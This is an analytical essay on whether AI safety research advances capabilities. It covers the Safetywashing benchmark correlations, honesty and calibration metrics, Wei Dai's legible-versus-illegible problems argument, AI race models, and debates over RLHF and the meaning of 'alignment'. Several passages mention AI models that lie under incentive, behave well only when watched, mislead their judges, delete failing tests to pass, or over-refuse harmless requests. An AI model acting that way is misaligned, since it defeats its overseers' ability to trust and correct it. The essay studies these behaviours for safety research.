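Hendrycks and Mazeika were also among the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, which in 2024 tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capabilities. The team collected results for 26 open chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, medicine and mathematics. To combine them into one number for each model, they computed

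$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} v_j\,z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on benchmark $j$, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The weights $v_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark results that varies most across models. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5 if all 12 weights were equal. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

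This single number accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so models that did well on one capabilities benchmark mostly did well on the others. A reader of the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked why they had not just averaged the results. A co-author replied that the method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, and that an average would probably lead to similar conclusions.

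The team then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capabilities benchmarks was 0.68. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have only been pretrained.

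| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored to match human preferences | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 0.78 | 0.80 |
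| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 0.62 | – |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| BBQ (ambiguous) | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities, so a company could improve its results on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The team suggested that tests of what a model knows tend to track capabilities, while tests of what it is inclined to do often do not. A model can know what is ethical without acting on it. The result for ETHICS is awkward for Hendrycks, who had helped create that benchmark and had recommended moral values as a training target that avoids capabilities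 externalities. It also supports the paper's warning that arguments about what a benchmark should measure are a poor guide to what it measures.

Sometimes a better metric can separate safety from capabilities. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. But this score combines two things:

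$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Suppose one model always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration term is zero for each. Their Brier scores are still 0.24 and 0.09, and since lower is better, the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A metric based on the calibration term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

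### Newer models and more benchmarks

Later studies support the division between knowledge and inclination. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of honesty similar to the one that Hendrycks, a co-author, had recommended. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, for example about the US poverty rate in 2020. Then they give it a reason to mislead someone on the same point. A model that contradicts its stated belief has lied, whereas one that repeats a mistaken belief is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

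Other tests of inclination give weaker and less consistent results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between the safety of models' choices in areas such as cybersecurity and their rating on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between the capabilities of 21 models and how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With newer models added, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16, with a margin of error that still included −0.44. None of these studies establishes that more capable models reliably behave better or worse.

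Small samples are especially risky in this kind of work. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The largest of the newer studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It found that several groups of safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with one another. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. For instance, the accuracy score on BBQ, which companies often report as their only measure of bias, behaved more like a test of reasoning. One BBQ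 question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by a language model tended to agree with one another, whatever they were meant to measure. In one of their analyses, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. The way a benchmark is scored can therefore partly explain why its results do or don't correlate with those of other benchmarks.

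Safety may also be too varied to capture in a single measure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' results, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and what the researchers call contextual harm) explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A technique can therefore improve one aspect of safety and worsen another, and an average of the two would hide this.

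### Five models and two techniques

An example with invented numbers shows how to use such data to judge a technique. Suppose five models have the capabilities scores below, and each is also scored out of 100 on an honesty test.

| Model | Capabilities | Safety | Safety expected from capabilities | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 43 | 41 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | 42 | 46 | −4 |
| 3 | 0 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
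| 4 | 1 | 60 | 56 | +4 |
| 5 | 2 | 59 | 61 | −2 |

The two rankings differ only in that models 1 and 2 have swapped places, as have models 4 and 5. Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. By the standards of *Safetywashing*, this honesty test mostly measures capabilities. But the correlation does not give the number of points of safety that normally come with a given gain in capabilities. For that we need the straight line that fits the five models best. The capabilities scores average zero, so the slope is the sum of each capabilities score times its safety score, divided by the sum of the squared capabilities scores. This is 50/10, or 5, and the line is

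$$\text{expected safety} = 51 + 5 \times \text{capabilities}$$

Now two teams each apply a technique to model 3. The first technique raises its capabilities score by 1 and its safety score by 6 points, to 57. The second raises capabilities by 0.1 and safety by 4 points, to 55. The first technique produces the higher safety score, but a model with a capabilities score of 1 would be expected to score 56 on safety anyway, so the model is only 1 point above the line. With the second technique, the expected safety score is 51.5, and the model is 3.5 points above it.

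A seemingly simpler measure, the safety gain divided by the capabilities gain, depends on the units of the tests. With the honesty test marked out of 100, the ratio is 6 for the first technique and 40 for the second. Both are above 1, so both techniques appear to help safety more than capabilities. If the test reports fractions instead, the ratios become 0.06 and 0.4, and both techniques appear to help capabilities more, even though the models haven't changed. The line avoids this problem because its slope also changes, to 0.05, and both techniques stay above it by the same proportions as before. The ratio is also misleadingly high for some techniques that do almost nothing. One that adds 0.1 points of safety and 0.001 of capabilities has a ratio of 100.

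Five models are too few to estimate the line's slope precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 8.7. The first technique could therefore be as much as 2.7 points below the line or 4.7 above it, while the second would be between 3.1 and 3.9 points above it. The slope hardly matters when a technique barely changes capabilities. This is a practical reason to follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter advice, even for someone who doesn't think capabilities gains are harmful.

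Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment to real data, using ranks and a capabilities score based on two knowledge tests. Some models with similar knowledge differed widely in safety. Amazon's Nova Lite scored 42% on GPQA and Mistral Large scored 44%, but they scored 0.76 and 0.24 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Higher AgentHarm scores are safer, though an agent that tries and fails also counts as safe. The developer accounted for a good deal of the difference in safety between models, which suggests that companies' choices matter but doesn't identify which ones.

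### Problems with the measure

The line describes the models that developers happened to build. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that more capable models usually came out later, when developers had more safety methods to apply, so capabilities and safety could rise together without one causing the other. If companies began to remove knowledge of weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also choose a set of models that gives the correlation they want. The co-author agreed that the correlations do not show causation and did not expect them all to persist in stronger models or with new safety methods, but defended them as a first step in working out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

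In the jailbreak results, more capable base models were much easier to push into harmful answers, but this relation was far weaker among chat models. Post-training probably changed it, so a line fitted to one kind of model can be wrong for the other. Testing the same model with and without a technique removes part of this difficulty, because it measures the technique's actual effects on safety and capabilities. Past models are then needed only for the slope, which estimates how much safety would have improved anyway.

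A safety property can also matter a great deal even if it correlates with capabilities. *Safetywashing* argues that safety researchers should leave such properties to others, because they will improve as models do. This division of work is reasonable, but it assumes that the properties will improve soon enough and far enough. If a model gives wrong medical advice today, a more accurate model later will do little for its current users. *Safetywashing* also accepts that a benchmark can correlate with capabilities because it fails to capture the property people worry about. In that case the high correlation is a reason to build a better benchmark, since the problem is still neglected.

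Even when the correlation is high, a technique can have plenty of room to help. Another reader noted that if all models score between 50 and 52 on a safety test, more capable models may always rank higher even though capabilities barely affect the scores. The co-author agreed that a safety technique could stand out clearly on such a test. The slope of the line shows how much scores change with capabilities, but the correlation in the team's main tables does not.

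The capabilities axis has problems too. It does not separate dangerous abilities from useful ones, and most of the 12 benchmarks in *Safetywashing* test things like common sense and school mathematics. It also mixes new abilities with greater usability, so the size of an externality can depend on the prompts. In Scale's comparison of the two davinci models, RLHF would appear to increase capabilities greatly when the prompts contain no examples, but to reduce them slightly when they do.

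Oversight methods are hard to measure for a different reason, which is that researchers designed them for models that don't exist yet. A method like debate may not help with a weak model and still be essential for a strong one. An effect can even reverse as models get larger. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered test scores for small models but raised them for large ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have researchers wait for others to build the stronger models. Waiting limits the capabilities externality, but until those models exist, researchers can't measure whether the method will work on them.

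*Safetywashing* is harsher about oversight. Because scores on QuALITY and GPQA track capabilities so closely, it concludes that many methods developed with such datasets are general capabilities work labeled as safety research. But the important result in an oversight experiment is how much better people judge answers when they have help, and the paper instead correlated the model's own GPQA score with capabilities. The criticism is fair to researchers who report only that their method answers more questions correctly, but not to Saunders and colleagues, who counted the flaws that people found with and without a model's critiques.

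Finally, both axes of the plane describe a model, so they don't measure the money and competitors that a popular product attracts, even though Hendrycks and Mazeika list competitive pressure among the things that make accidents more likely.

### Applying the test to feedback and oversight

RLHF's position on the plane depends on how capabilities and safety are measured. Its effect on GPT-4's exam scores was close to zero when the prompt included worked examples, so on that measure almost any safety gain would put it above the line. There is some evidence of a gain in handling harmful requests, since Bai and colleagues' models were much harder to provoke when their training included comparisons for harmlessness. But if a model also refuses more harmless requests, as strict models tend to, it is unclear how much of the gain to count as safety.

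Post-training seems to have worsened calibration. *Safetywashing* reports that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. RLHF may not account for all of the increase, because the chat models had gone through various mixtures of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. RLHF most reliably improves how much people prefer a model's answers, but that preference cannot count as evidence of safety here, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both track capabilities. The fact that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers therefore doesn't show that it was safer.

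Published results on process rewards are mostly about capabilities. Lightman and colleagues showed that a process reward model was better than an outcome reward model at picking out correct solutions to MATH problems. MATH is one of the 12 benchmarks in the capabilities score, so by this test their result is a capabilities gain, and they did not measure safety. Uesato and colleagues measured something closer to safety, the share of right answers that contain a wrong step, but got nearly the same results from training with process rewards as with outcome rewards. Neither team tested whether process supervision helps people notice deception.

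Critique models are even harder to classify, because they change the judge as well as the model. CriticGPT's success at finding bugs improves oversight, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved judgements. Without a measurement of that model's capabilities, the test cannot show whether the technique helps safety more than capabilities.

The prover–verifier game was measured on both capabilities and safety, if we count readable solutions as a safety property, but whether it helped safety more depends on which model the helpful prover is compared with. Compared with the model before training, the helpful prover is more capable, but its solutions are no more readable. Compared with a model trained only to get right answers, it writes more readable solutions but is somewhat less capable. The second comparison is better if a company would otherwise have trained for right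 answers alone, and the first is better if it would not have trained the model further at all.

Chen and colleagues nearly ran the full test on their automated repairs. They measured safety before and after each repair, and they checked for an alignment tax by rejecting methods that clearly lowered general test scores. The same scores could reveal a capabilities externality if researchers also reported increases.

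## Whether fixing visible problems brings deployment forward

A safety technique can speed up AI without making any model more capable. If a company has a model good enough to sell but is holding it back because of a fault, fixing the fault brings the release forward. A plot of safety against capabilities would show the fix only as a safety gain.

### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai made a general argument of this kind in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, and he had been trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment.

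Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see or understand it. It is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. His argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a model, or to let others deploy it, while problems they understand appear unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while problems they don't understand remain unsolved.
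3. Solving the legible problems therefore brings forward the deployment of very powerful AI.
4. This leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

He concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce the risk of human extinction and may do harm, much as capabilities research does. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. Solving it after that removes a reason to wait, so the work can become harmful if other problems are still illegible.

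Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons and models that say they want to exterminate humanity. He left illegible examples out of the post because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but published a list separately after many people asked. Judging by the discussion, the illegible problems he has in mind seem to include unsolved questions in moral philosophy. One commenter proposed gradual disempowerment as an example, in which people slowly lose control of society to AI systems even though each system does what its owner wants.

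### When a fix changes the release date

An example with invented dates shows when the argument works. Let $C$ be the month in which a model becomes capable enough to release, $V$ the month in which researchers solve its visible problems and $H$ the month in which they solve its hidden ones. If leaders wait only for the first two, the release month $R$ and the months of exposure $E$, during which people use the model with its hidden problems unsolved, are

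$$R = \max(C, V), \qquad E = \max(0,\; H - R)$$

| Case | Capable enough | Visible solved | Hidden solved | Release | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 36 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Visible work 6 months faster | 24 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Visible work 18 months faster | 24 | 18 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Slower capabilities | 40 | 36 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Slower capabilities, visible work 6 months faster | 40 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
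| Leaders understand the hidden problems too | 24 | 36 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Saving six months on the visible problems brings the release forward by six months, but saving 18 months brings it forward by only 12, because the company then has to wait for the model to become capable enough. In the two cases with slower capabilities, faster work on visible problems changes nothing. A fix brings the release forward only if it removes the last obstacle, and others, such as a shortage of chips, can remain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experience, though the advantage of going first can also make them release too early.

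The last row shows why Dai wants to make hidden problems legible. The exposure disappears, though people wait two more years for the model. Hidden problems might also become legible without any campaign to persuade leaders. One commenter thought that Dai's disagreement with other safety researchers was largely about whether this would happen, since many of them expect problems to become obvious as AI improves.

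### Visible problems as a first step

Dai recognised that the dispute over RLHF had raised the same issue, and he restated Christiano's defence that RLHF laid foundations for later methods. In Dai's terms, solving a less legible problem, such as aligning systems that people can't supervise unaided, may first require solving a more legible one, such as aligning current models.

The table assumes that work on visible problems does nothing to solve the hidden ones. Suppose instead that research on the hidden problems takes 24 months and can't start until the visible ones are solved. From the same starting point, solving the visible problems six months sooner moves the release to month 30 and the hidden solution to month 54, so the exposure stays at 24 months. Solving them 18 months sooner moves the release to month 24 and the hidden solution to month 42, so the exposure falls to 18 months. In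 this case, faster work on visible problems never increases the exposure. But if each month saved brings the hidden solution forward by only half a month, the exposure grows by half a month for every month the release is brought forward.

Dai said he would question how strong the dependence is and how promising the current approaches to the harder problem are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. This last reply seems strong for questions about what an AI system ought to value, since work on them doesn't seem to require a better-behaved chatbot first. It is weaker for research on how models deceive their overseers, which needs models capable of deception.

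Another commenter argued that work on a problem may be most valuable when the problem becomes legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in experiments and test their solutions. Dai compares legible and illegible problems that are equally tractable, but in practice legible problems are usually easier to make progress on.

### Does RLHF hide problems or make them worse?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed with much of Dai's conclusion but not with his reason. He was not very worried that progress on legible problems would give people false confidence. He thought the methods people use to make that progress often make the illegible problems worse, and gave RLHF as his central example. The robot gripper that fooled its human judges shows how this could happen.

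If Wentworth is right, a fix can do harm even when it doesn't change the release date. Suppose a technique solves the visible problems six months sooner but adds six months to the work on the hidden ones. In the table's starting case, exposure rises from 24 months to 36. With slower capabilities, the release stays at month 40, but exposure still rises from 20 months to 26.

Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's form of argument, that people should avoid a plainly good change because others will respond to it badly. He gave the usual reply, that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one, that people should fix the bad response, but did not fully endorse either. Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same form, because a more capable model does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and its builders also say they are making something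 good. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. That distinction is clear for someone training a larger model but less clear for a theorist whose result others might use to train one.

Critics had earlier made the related argument that RLHF hides problems, so that people can't study them or no longer feel they need to. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. He also argued that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that matter most, such as a model misleading the people who judge it.

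He also doubted that leaving visible problems in place would force companies to find deeper solutions, since he expected them to adopt RLHF later or make do with cruder fixes. In terms of the example, he thought $V$ would arrive at about the same time without RLHF. He compared keeping AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow it down, with opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

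These answers are convincing about researchers inside an AI company, who can train whatever versions of a model they need, but less so about policymakers, who mostly see the finished product. A polite chatbot may give policymakers a poor idea of what the same model would do after different training.

### Companies that release anyway

Several readers rejected Dai's first premise, which one of them called "the halt assumption". That commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Microsoft's release of Sydney also fits this view.

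If companies release a model as soon as it is capable enough, work on visible problems cannot bring the release forward, and it shortens the time people spend using a model with known faults. A commenter applied this argument to Carlsmith's new job, which involved the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter argued that Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down because of a mediocre document, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

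Dai responded by narrowing his claim to the safety problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it covers much less safety research and requires working out which problems those are. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests one way to tell. A company that shares a safety researcher's beliefs will choose the measures that reduce risk most efficiently. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose measures that satisfy those groups, and what satisfies them depends partly on what they can understand and verify. In the second kind of company, legible problems are the most likely to delay a release.

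The argument doesn't require certainty that leaders will wait. Suppose they wait for a visible fix with probability $p$, and otherwise release the model once it is capable enough. In the table's starting case, finishing the fix a month sooner has two possible effects. If the leaders were waiting, people use the model for one more month with its hidden problems. If they were not, people use it for one month less with its visible problems. Where a month of hidden problems does harm $h$ and a month of visible ones does harm $v$, the faster fix does more harm than good when

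$$p\,h > (1-p)\,v$$

If visible and hidden problems are equally harmful, fixing the visible ones does net harm only if leaders would more likely than not have waited without the fix. If the hidden problems are ten times as harmful, the probability of waiting only has to be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. So people who fear extinction can accept Dai's argument even if they doubt that companies are careful. The calculation leaves out any good the model does and any help the fix gives to research on hidden problems, both of which count in favour of the fix.

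Events in 2026 give some evidence that visible problems can delay a release. In April Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, saying it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with new safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. It described these safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

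The US government then imposed export controls on both of Anthropic's new models on 12 June, and lifted them after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In both cases somebody held back a model because of a problem they understood, and released it after a fix. Nobody outside the company knows how long Anthropic would have waited without a fix.

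A visible problem may now be all that is still delaying the release of some models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, though some think the problem is fixable. If the companies are waiting for that reason, a fix would bring the release forward, as Dai's argument implies. Public release may also be the wrong date to track, because a powerful model can cause a disaster earlier, during training or testing.

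This offers only limited support for the critics' argument about ChatGPT, because there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was waiting for RLHF before releasing a chatbot to the public.

### Spending safety on speed

The leaders Dai describes release a dangerous model because they don't see the remaining danger, but developers in a race might see it and release the model anyway. Drivers who feel protected by a seatbelt may drive a little faster, an effect called risk compensation, and competition can make this effect stronger.

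Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model, by the political scientist Robert Trager and four colleagues, of how safety discoveries affect competing AI companies. Each company chooses how much risk to accept in exchange for performance, which helps it beat its rivals. When a discovery makes every level of performance safer, companies can keep their performance and be safer, or accept more risk to gain performance. Competition can lead them to accept so much more risk that the whole safety gain is lost. The discovery most reliably makes everyone safer when companies are already so reckless that more performance is too expensive, because they then can't trade the extra safety for performance. The model leaves out the possibility that the discovery also enables higher performance.

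Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a safety improvement can raise the total risk. They model two states racing to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2, use a weaker version it understands better. Using the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, which gives the states a reason to wait.

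The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is $-e$, where $e$ measures how hostile the states are. Both get $-1$ if there is a disaster. Since $e$ is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. They can see each other's progress and know the risks. Where several equilibria are possible, the analysis uses the safest one.

In one example, $e$ is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster per use, and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level each period. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The model gives the following results with these values.

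| Risk per use of a state's most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if they draw level, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both use the powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they can | 17% |
| 6% | Both always use the most powerful version they can | 6% |

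Reducing the risk per use from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the overall risk, because the states stop being careful. Below about 17%, they have already stopped being careful, so further improvements reduce the overall risk. States that are more hostile start using the powerful version at higher levels of risk, so safety improvements begin to help sooner. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a partial safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the overall risk, or work on making the weaker version safer.

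This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement can also raise total risk in the model it describes, but only under conditions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. It expects risk compensation to reduce the benefit of safety research more often than reverse it.

A different model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives the opposite result. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, partly because a firm above the threshold has a shorter wait for safety to catch up. A firm that is 3 units above the threshold has to wait 6 periods if safety advances by 0.5 units per period, but only 4 if it advances by 0.75. Racing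 can be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. The model assumes that both firms can see exactly where the threshold is, so it has no illegible problems.

There is little evidence on whether real developers take more risks when development becomes safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development while competing in a simplified race. Their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race, not on how risky those choices were. If AI companies behave the same way, a safety improvement won't make them more reckless, and most of its benefit will remain.

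## What counts as alignment, and what counts as safety-washing

People who argue about RLHF use the word "alignment" in at least three senses, and success in one sense may be no evidence of success in another. A company can use the word for training its chatbot to be polite, and a researcher can use it for seeking proof that a future system would never deceive its developers.

Under Christiano's narrow 2018 definition, a model is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition leaves out skill, so an assistant that tries to book the right train but misreads the timetable is aligned but incompetent.

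AI companies often use "alignment" to mean that a model follows instructions and the company's content rules. OpenAI used the word roughly this way in January 2022, when it announced InstructGPT under the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions".

People who fear a catastrophe usually want more than either of these. They want good reason to be confident that a very capable system will not turn against people. Even a harmless model would not meet this standard without evidence that people can rely on it.

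Three cases show how far these senses diverge.

| Case | Is it trying to do what its operator wants? | Does it follow instructions and content rules? | Does this justify confidence in a very capable system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot becomes more polite | Perhaps | Yes, if the rules ask for politeness | Hardly at all |
| A coding model becomes more obedient | Usually | Instructions yes, content rules perhaps not | Very little |
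| A model behaves well only when watched | No | It appears to in every test | No |

Politeness training might change what a chatbot is trying to do, or only its choice of words. An obedient coding model will mostly do what its operator wants, but if told to make every test pass, it may delete the tests that fail. It may also write malware on request, just as early InstructGPT models followed other harmful instructions. A model that behaves well only when watched is the hardest case, because testing a model usually means watching it. Human judges would rate its answers as highly as an honest model's, and a reward model trained on their ratings would too. Labellers' preference for InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that it followed instructions, weaker evidence about its aims, and almost no evidence about more capable systems.

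Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues criticised the vagueness of the word "alignment" in *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023). In political theory, an "empty signifier" is a word that many groups can rally behind because it has no settled meaning. Kirk and colleagues asked researchers to state which aspects of a model's behaviour they care about, how they define those aspects and who chose the definitions. For InstructGPT, the answer would be mainly helpfulness, as judged by contractors following OpenAI's guidelines.

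### Anthropic's three kinds of research

Anthropic divided its research into three categories in 2023. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for example through more efficient training or better reinforcement learning algorithms. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. Anthropic puts RLHF in this category, along with Constitutional AI, debate and work on reducing bias. "Alignment science" investigates whether models really are aligned, how well the training methods work and whether they will still work on more capable models. It includes interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team that builds defences and alignment science to a red team that looks for weaknesses in them.

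The company said it found this division useful partly because safety researchers kept debating whether RLHF was "really" safety research. The company believed it was, mainly because later oversight methods built on RLHF.

These categories sort research by its purpose, so the same work can fall under two of them. An improvement to PPO is capabilities research, but a team that improves PPO while training a model on people's preferences could call it alignment capabilities. Helpfulness is also one of the goals of alignment capabilities, so the category includes almost anything that customers would appreciate. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment capabilities techniques are often economically valuable, though they don't have to be. Making a chatbot polite or a coding model obedient would count as alignment capabilities. Detecting a model that behaves well only when watched would be alignment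 science, and a critic who asks what safety was gained is mostly asking for results of that kind. The label also affects what gets published, because Anthropic generally does not publish what it classes as capabilities research.

Christiano defends his work on RLHF, but he has warned against vaguely associating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. He thinks each project needs its own argument that it helps with an important failure. He is enthusiastic about training models to give correct answers where people can't easily judge them and no other feedback exists, and about work on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. He would also like researchers to deliberately create small versions of the most dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Saunders and colleagues' search for flaws that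 a model could detect but didn't explain fits this list well, while another round of preference training to make a chatbot more pleasant doesn't.

### "Pragmatism and Pessimization"

Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) goes much further, arguing that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the previous decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning". Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, posted the essay on LessWrong that summer.

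Ngo calls the approach behind this "pragmatic alignment". Its followers justified projects by their expected effect on how AGI would turn out, and almost never challenged colleagues who misused such arguments. Nobody can check what would have happened without a given project, so researchers could easily imagine a way theirs had helped. Others let weak justifications stand because they were afraid to criticise powerful people. Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He includes himself in the criticism. He once downvoted a post critical of OpenAI, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating the company.

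He concludes that people who pessimize should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them accountable. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he thinks judging that would take more large-scale reasoning about consequences than he can do reliably.

The essay's most useful new evidence concerns WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the web. John Schulman was working on it at OpenAI when Ngo joined in 2021, and Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Ngo understands that ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". If that is right, safety researchers contributed to ChatGPT even if RLHF did not work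 much better than imitation, because they also helped build the question-and-answer system around it. This account rests on Ngo's memory and an unnamed colleague. A commenter who was at OpenAI at the time recalls telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously poor.

Ngo's account of DeepMind relies partly on *The Infinity Machine*, a book by Sebastian Mallaby. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, doubted that language alone could lead to general intelligence. Mallaby credits Geoffrey Irving's arrival from OpenAI with turning DeepMind towards large language models. Irving started work on Gopher, the company's first, in 2020, then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo recalls colleagues arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. He finds it hard to believe they meant this, because they then applied reinforcement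 learning to language models. The inconsistency is smaller than he suggests, since someone could reasonably think that a short stage of RLHF, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, is less risky than training an agent by trial and error from the start.

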